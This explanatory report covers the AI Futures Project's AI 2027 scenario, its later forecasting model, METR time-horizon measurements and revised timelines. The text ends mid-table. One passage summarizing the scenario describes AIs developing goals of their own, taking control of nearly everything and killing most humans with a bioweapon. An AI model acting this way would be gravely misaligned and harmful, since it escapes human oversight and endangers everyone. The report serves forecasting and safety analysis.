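# The AI Futures Project in late 2025: the AI Futures Model and the first grading of AI 2027

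## What AI 2027 predicted, and what its authors were saying by late 2025

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it after leaving the company in mid-2024. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI during 2027, and by the end of that year they are far better than the best humans at every mental task. About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks. On 31 December 2025 the group released a rebuilt forecasting model with later dates, and in February 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

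The project grew out of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo went year by year through what he expected from AI. Some of his predictions were wrong, such as a rise in AI-generated propaganda. But he foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, tells this history and presents the new scenario as the sequel Kokotajlo had promised. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote the first draft in early 2024 and later worked on the numerical forecasts. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean were co-authors, and Alexander volunteered to rewrite the drafts in livelier prose.

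### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but often make mistakes. Out of public view, coding agents are already saving programmers hours or even days. By early 2026, AI help makes software research go 1.5 times as fast as humans alone. In early 2027, AIs take over the coding, China steals OpenBrain's trained model, and a feedback loop begins in which better AIs do better AI research, which produces better AIs.

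*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimated that the loop would make software progress 5 times as fast as with humans alone once AIs could do all the coding, 25 times as fast once they could do all the research, and 2,000 times as fast at superintelligence. The AI 2027 story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, a little earlier than the supplement's median forecast of April 2028, which already assumed that AI would master coding in March 2027.

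Evidence then emerges that the AIs have goals of their own. An employee leaks it to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. AI 2027 has an ending for each outcome of the vote. In the "race" ending, the AIs come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works. Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on a few months being enough, but had trouble finding a realistic one.

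The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began and that the supplements on dates came late in the project, so the year was not the output of a calculation. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the supplements mostly explained the authors' reasoning and changed the story only in places, such as the spacing of the milestones.

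### Time horizons

Much of the later argument about dates depends on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The measure grades an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each human completion time. The chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

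OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work before it fails; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks.

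The measure attracted forecasters because it had grown so regularly. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months, and from 2024 on about every 3.5 months, though the faster figure rested on few models. In *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended the trend until it reached the horizon they thought full automation of coding would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central guess for that horizon was tasks of a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The gap matters less than it seems to because growth is exponential. Ten working years is about 80 times a month and a half, or a little over six doublings, which would take some 28 months at their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling.

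### The milestones

The group forecasts dates for named milestones, some from April 2025 and some from the December model. The list below runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | – |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Do the work of the company's best coders, faster and in many copies | March 2027 |
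| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research, with judgement to match the best human researcher's | August 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | – |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice their own lead over the median professional | December 2027 |

The two coding milestones differ in how efficient the AIs must be. For SC, Lifland and Jurkovic required that a company using 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. AC, the new headline milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), requires much less. With the same 5%, the AIs need only get as much coding done as the human staff would without any AI help.

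SAR adds what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The April definition of SAR also included the thirtyfold speed and numbers, but the December definition does not, so SAR dates from the two models are not quite comparable.

The group defines TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once, if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It defines ASI by a gap in skill, which it converts into standard deviations. If the best human in a field were four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence would be eight above the best human, and so twelve above the median.

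The group mostly avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people define it in so many ways. When Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for AGI, they mean roughly TED-AI.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. Two ways to summarize it as a single date are the mode, which is the most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

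Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades after that. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2028 and reaches 50% midway through 2029, which is the median. Naming 2027 as the most likely year is therefore consistent with a 70% chance that AGI arrives later.

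Such a spread is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of late dates. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, explained why AI forecasts tend to have this shape in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written in April 2025. Events such as a war over Taiwan or strict new regulation can delay AI by more than any lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Each of these events is unlikely on its own, so a story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves them all out and runs too smoothly and too fast. Harms predicted that people would later look back on AI 2027 as too fast, and he wished its authors had given that warning more prominently.

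At publication, the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for AGI was 2027. Lifland put it more loosely to AXRP, saying that practically everyone on the team counted 2027 among the most likely years. Their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, puts the April 2025 medians for AGI at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Alexander's launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers take the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

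### The dispute over the title

Kokotajlo's median had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025, and Lifland's was at 2033 by July. In November Kokotajlo wrote online that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved his median to 2035 the same month, based on early results from the new model.

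After Kokotajlo's remark, critics asked why the scenario still had 2027 in its title when its lead author expected AGI around 2030, and some wanted it renamed or retracted. Kokotajlo answered that when the scenario came out, 2027 had been his mode and his median was already later. He had put the probability of powerful AI by 2027 at about 40%, and the rest of the team had put it somewhat lower. On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's front page saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been somewhat later.

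Kokotajlo had the stronger case against the charge that the team had claimed AGI would come in 2027 and was now backing out. The longer medians were public from the first day, and changing an estimate does not show that the earlier scenario was dishonest. The critics had a better case about how people would read the title. Before the note, the front page gave the medians only in a footnote, and few readers of a story named after a year will look for the range of forecasts behind it. Kokotajlo has since written that *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, another title the team considered, would have been better.

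The confusion continued after the note. When newspapers covered the December model in January 2026, several compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved two years between April and November, from 2028 to 2030, but measuring from the 2027 in the title gives three. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong "but tricky", and conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

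Forecast dates were a small part of what the AI Futures Project published that autumn, as its blog's post list shows. On 21 October Alex Kastner described how the chief executive of an AI company could quietly take over the world, a danger that *AI 2027* had mostly passed over. On 28 October Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo called for testing AI policy proposals against concrete scenarios. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article published in *Asterisk* magazine on 12 November, set out what the scenario's authors agreed on with two of their best-known opponents, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. On 9 December Nick Marsh offered two early priorities for American policy on AGI. The group released its new model three weeks later.

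## How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates the research of a leading AI company, starting in the 2010s and running for decades. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company doubles its training hardware and finds methods that need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

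As effective compute grows, AIs get better at coding, which lets the company set up experiments faster, and develop better research taste, which lets it learn more from each experiment. The experiments make software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. The formulas for this loop never change, but the AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages because the loop behaves differently once AIs have taken over coding, and again once they have taken over research as a whole.

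Earlier models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, have a similar loop, but they estimate the effective compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. The team thinks METR's time horizons are now better evidence, and uses them to estimate the effective compute needed for AC.

### Stage 1: from today's AI to the Automated Coder

Like the April 2025 forecast, this stage starts by extending METR's trend to the horizon that AC would need. The team then makes three corrections.

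The first is for slowing inputs. Limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting will probably stop compute and staff from growing as fast as they do now. Lifland gave AXRP the example of Anthropic's research staff. He thought it had been roughly tripling every year and that the company could not keep up that pace into the 2030s. The model therefore ties time horizons to effective compute instead of the calendar, so horizons grow more slowly when effective compute does.

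AI assistance has the opposite effect. The share of coding tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tasks that still need humans delay the rest, so the speedup stays modest until AIs can do nearly all of them. With Lifland's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by only about 10% at the end of 2025.

The third correction accounts for the possibility that the trend is faster than exponential, with each doubling of the horizon requiring less additional effective compute than the one before. It greatly affects the dates and is the most disputed correction.

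### The simple extrapolation

Without the corrections, the forecast is a short calculation:

months to AC = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's medians in December 2025 as a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required 80% horizon of three years. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by then was 32 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 2,000 working hours a year, three years is 6,000 hours, which is 11,250 times 32 minutes, or about 13.5 doublings. At 5.5 months each, they take 74 months, so AC arrives in early 2032. With a doubling time of 4 months, closer to the pace since 2024, they take 54 months and AC arrives in mid-2030.

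Kokotajlo also ran the full model with a purely exponential trend and his other settings unchanged. It reached AC in 2034, five years later than with his preferred faster-than-exponential trend. With the 4-month doubling time, it reached AC in 2030. The 2034 date is about two years later than the simple calculation gives, while the 2030 date is about the same. This is probably because the slower trend runs further into the years when growth in compute and staff slows, while the faster one reaches AC before the slowdown matters much.

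### Stage 2: from coding to research taste

An AC can write the code for any experiment, but the company has limited computing power to run them. Lifland told AXRP that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times. Better taste is less limited by computing power because it raises the value of every experiment. If taste becomes five times as good, the company gets five times as much research out of the same computing power.

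The team measures AI taste on a human scale. The median researcher at an AI company scores 1, and a one-in-a-thousand researcher scores about 3.7, which means they get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI taste rises as effective compute grows, and AIs replace the researchers whose taste they surpass. Stage 2 ends with SAR, when an AI matches the best researcher while using 1% of the company's computing power.

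How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI taste already is when AC arrives, and how quickly it improves. There is almost no direct evidence on how good AI taste will be when AC arrives. Kokotajlo spot-checked his default run and found that when AI multiplies coding speed by ten, the AIs have the taste of a median researcher at an AI company. He thought that was "about right", but he was judging by intuition rather than data.

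### Stage 3: from automated research to superintelligence

After SAR, human researchers no longer contribute, and the simulation tracks how fast the AIs improve themselves. Some runs reach ASI within months. In others the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more chips. The team converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than the one for SAR.

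Much depends on whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate, with no additional chips and no further help from coding. Two parameters decide this:

- *m* is the number of factors of ten by which research effort grows, through better taste, when software efficiency grows tenfold.
- *β* (beta) is the number of factors of ten by which the total stock of past research must grow to make software ten times as efficient. A higher *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

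Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than *β*. The team's median values are 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*. With these values, a tenfold gain in efficiency requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but makes the AIs only about 1.8 times as productive, so each tenfold gain takes longer than the last.

The team expresses the result as *b*, the length of each doubling of AI R&D uplift relative to the doubling before. AI R&D uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research as a whole. The formula is

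b = 2^((β/m) − 1) = 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1) ≈ 1.2

With *m* at 0.248, software must become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double research effort, which is one doubling of uplift. Because ideas get harder to find, the next 16-fold gain needs 2.4 times as much research as the last one. The AIs now work twice as fast, so that gain takes 1.2 times as long (2.4 ÷ 2).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

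| Doubling | Length if b = 1.2 | Total so far | Length if b = 0.7 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 14.4 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 20.4 |
| 3rd | 17.3 | 43.7 | 5.9 | 26.3 |
| 4th | 20.7 | 64.4 | 4.1 | 30.4 |
| 5th | 24.9 | 89.3 | 2.9 | 33.3 |

The total time grows without limit when *b* is 1.2, but never passes 40 months when *b* is 0.7. In the second case, the first doubling takes 12 months and the rest repeat the whole series at 70% of its length, so the total T is 12 + 0.7T, which gives T = 40. Taken literally, this means uplift would become infinite in month 40. Progress would actually run into limits on how efficient software can be, which the full simulation includes but this formula leaves out.

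In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, *b* is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7. So with these settings, acceleration from taste alone is less likely than not. The takeoff from AC to ASI can still be fast when *b* is above 1, because the company keeps buying chips and coding still helps a little.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, has a similar condition. In their model, progress accelerates only if a parameter *r* is greater than 1. *r* falls as ideas get harder to find and as researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. They estimate *r* mainly from how quickly AIs have become cheaper to run at a given level of performance. The AI Futures team thinks taste would drive most of such an explosion, so it tries to estimate taste directly, though there is much less data on it.

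### Which inputs are measurements

The AI Futures Project says that some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The main ones are below.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons up to now | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | Judgement, informed by METR's trend |
| Horizon required for AC | Guess |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Mostly a guess, with some weight on fitting past data |
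| Future growth in compute and staff | Projection |
| Gap in taste between top and median researchers | Mostly surveys |
| How fast AI taste improves (with the gap above, this gives *m*) | How quickly AIs passed through the human range on other measures |
| How fast ideas get harder to find (*β*) | Fitted to the history of AI progress since the 2010s |

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Lifland and Kokotajlo each give a range of values for every input, with some values more likely than others. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats this many times. If AC arrives by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability of AC by 2030 is 40%. Some of the inputs are correlated. A run in which coding ability improves quickly also tends to have fast-improving taste, so early AC dates tend to come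 with fast takeoffs.

The method shows how uncertainty about the inputs leads to uncertainty about the dates. It cannot show whether the ranges are sensible or the equations correct, so both forecasters adjust the output by hand before giving their own views.

### Is the trend faster than exponential?

The main argument that time horizons are growing, or will grow, faster than exponentially rests on a hypothetical AI that beats the best humans at coding tasks of every length. Its success rate would not drop to 50% at any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend only ever reaches a finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The change could be sudden, but Lifland expects a gradual one, in which AIs first improve most on the longest tasks.

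Lifland also argues that an AI must learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but needs little more to go from 100-year projects to 500-year ones, because by then it already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course. He gave a 90% probability that the trend is faster than exponential. To decide how much faster, he wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, and only then checked what those answers implied for the model.

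In the simple extrapolation with Kokotajlo's numbers, if each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the 13.5 doublings take 42 months instead of 74, and AC arrives in mid-2029. If each takes 99% as long, they take 70 months, close to the exponential case. In the full model, the reduction applies to the effective compute each doubling needs, and only indirectly to the months. Changing this parameter alone can move AC from 2028 to 2049 in that model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

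Past data do not settle whether the trend is exponential or faster. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But a trend that will bend upward in 2028 could look exponential until 2025. The trend got steeper in 2024, but Kokotajlo, who favours the faster-than-exponential version, did not count this as support. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to go to infinity. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and could not keep scaling it at that pace.

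Lifland's theory makes one prediction that could be tested with METR's data. If AIs are improving most on long tasks, their success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should widen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fitted this prediction well, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. But that was one model with very wide error bars, and in August 2026 Lifland said the flattening might not be happening yet.

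The endpoint argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish when horizons would become infinite. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a model in which that happens in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that this was a problem and said it was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them are willing to extrapolate.

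### The required horizon and the reliance on METR

The horizon that AC requires is also a guess. Kokotajlo's median was three years and Lifland's was 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which adds 30 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, but only 6 months if each takes 90% as long as the last. If the trend accelerates strongly, the required horizon matters less, but the forecast depends more on the shape of the curve, which is disputed.

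The meaning of a three-year horizon is also unclear. A person on a three-year project gets feedback from managers and colleagues throughout. METR's tasks include no such feedback, so the definition does not specify how much the AI may receive.

In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and three working years is 375 times that. Even below 16 hours the evidence is thin. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer, to 31. But humans had done only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other times are estimates. With the new set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because scores for old models went down and scores for recent ones went up. Cutting Kokotajlo's doubling time by the same proportion would bring AC forward by 15 months in the simple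 extrapolation, with no change in the AIs themselves.

Kokotajlo was "quite nervous" about relying so much on this one trend. He pointed out that the people who set the times for longer tasks seemed to be more skilled than those who did the short ones. Because of how the curve is fitted, an AI can also get better at some tasks and receive a shorter horizon as a result. His larger worry was that each doubling of the horizon requires tasks that take twice as long to build and to time. He feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, perhaps just when it mattered whether horizons were rising sharply. By August 2026 Lifland considered the existing tasks "basically saturated". That month the team added methods based on uplift and revenue.

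In his note, Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. He built a version with 8 that does not use time horizons, rules out faster-than-exponential growth in capabilities, and never fully automates research. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development was still 2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and took his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around, so his result is not independent confirmation. It suggests, however, that a model can produce a date in the early 2030s without METR's trend if compute and software efficiency keep growing at roughly their current rates.

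### What the model leaves out

The team sets the path of the company's chip supply in advance, so the model leaves out the possibility that AIs increase that supply by designing better chips, running chip factories or enlarging the whole economy. The team thinks the model therefore underestimates the probability of reaching ASI within ten years of AC. Largely for this reason, Lifland puts the probability of getting from AC to ASI in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. A company with a vast supply of AI researchers might also switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which would speed up takeoff further.

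The model has no separate input for training data and implicitly assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. If companies struggle to produce good training material for very long tasks, AC will arrive later than the model predicts. Lifland guessed that including data would delay AC "a bit". He moved his own forecast later for that reason and to allow for mistakes the team had not found.

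## Why the forecast dates moved later, and how they fared in 2026

With every input set to Lifland's median, the April 2025 model forecast a Superhuman Coder (SC) in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, with his updated medians, forecast one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup of research by AIs short of SC | About 2 years later |
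| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | About 1 year later |

The last change fixed an omission in the April model, which treated labour as the only input to software progress. Extra AI researchers therefore counted in full even if the company had no spare chips to test their ideas.

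The gap depends on the baseline. The January 2027 date comes from extending time horizons along a faster-than-exponential trend. With an exponential trend, the same method gave September 2028, which shrinks the gap to three and a quarter years. The team chose the earlier date for the comparison because the December model's trend is also faster than exponential at its median settings.

Very little of the shift came from watching AI in 2025, so the later dates were not a sign that AI had stalled. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected, and that figure doesn't account for the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The team wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

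### How much early AI help speeds up research

The April model overestimated how much AIs short of SC speed up research, partly because it ignored diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research speed, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The team had not realized they were assuming this.

The December model allows for diminishing returns through *β*, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find and has a median of 0.315. If research effort is growing steadily and AI permanently doubles it, the accumulated stock of research eventually becomes twice what it would have been. Software then becomes 2^(1/0.315), or about 9, times as efficient as it would have been without AI's contribution. After that, efficiency grows at its old rate. For progress to stay faster, AI's contribution has to keep rising.

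The April model also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI R&D before SC. It estimated this uplift for the present and for SC, then interpolated between the two on a logarithmic scale. An AI halfway to SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, got the halfway value on that scale. If uplift is 1.1 today and 5 at SC, the halfway value is √(1.1 × 5), or about 2.3. The December model gives much lower intermediate values. The team attributed half of this difference to a bug in the old interpolation and half to having chosen an optimistic method.

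In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the April model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting to its assumed speedups and its faster-than-exponential trend. On that trend, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, or 45 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months. This was true for any starting horizon, so the current measured horizon had little influence on the forecast date. Lifland corrected the model that summer, and in December the team conceded that its speedups had been too high but kept the faster-than-exponential trend.

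### The forecasters' own dates

The forecasters' personal views moved less than the model did. In April 2025, Lifland's SC median was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes. In December he again chose a later date than the model's. With his settings, the new model's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2030, but his all-things-considered median was mid-2032, with 10th and 90th percentiles of mid-2027 and 2085.

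Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC, late 2029, and widened the range. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He intuitively expected AC in less than five years, with events following roughly the sequence in AI 2027 a year or two late. He thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model.

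In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The AI Futures Project's published history of both forecasts shows that much of the change came before the December release. Kokotajlo moved his date in August 2025 after a discussion with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland moved his in July because of corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The new model's early results didn't affect his date until November.

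The same post corrected two errors in coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, and they had presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings, which give later dates. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

The December model also predicted a slower takeoff. The April forecast had a median of about 13 months from SC to superintelligence, and the new model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff that fast. The main cause was a lower estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste. The new model also gave lower odds of a very slow takeoff, because it lets the company's supply of chips grow. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised to 30%.

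### The spring and summer of 2026

In December, Kokotajlo thought AI progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. He listed developments that would change his mind, including benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. By April, the benchmark trend had continued, and revenue at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was still growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

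The AI Futures Project responded by moving Kokotajlo's AC median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Both forecasters had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one.

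The doubling time mattered most. In the simple extrapolation from December, cutting it to 4 months brings AC forward by 20 months, and cutting the required horizon brings it forward by another six months. METR's enlarged set of tasks accounts for some of the shorter doubling time, so part of the April revision comes from a change in measurement.

The August update reduced the reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

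months to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. These put AC 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, away, in May 2028. The full model predicts AC somewhat sooner because its doubling times shorten as AIs take over more of the work.

This method doesn't require guessing what a three-year time horizon means, but nobody has measured today's uplift well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the average was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 puts AC in May 2029 and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. The growth rate is also uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in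 seven months, but the first was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean.

The team's other new method extrapolates revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, about a year's progress at the current rate. The forecasters extended that relationship, with some allowance for slower growth, to the revenue they thought a company with AC would have.

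Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was "struck" by this and became somewhat more confident. But the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he settled on his inputs.

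| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time in August, chose January 2029. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, and Kokotajlo's was April 2030. From August, the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts did not make clear whether they allowed for regulation or a deliberate pause, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with them.

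### METR's report on Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

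The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

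The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

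Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that they depended on redacted material, much of which it said had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

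### The November forecast

Five days later the team abandoned its August dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had thought SAR before 2029 only as likely as not. In his version of the model, the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%.

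The new date came from several rough extrapolations and from the existing model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
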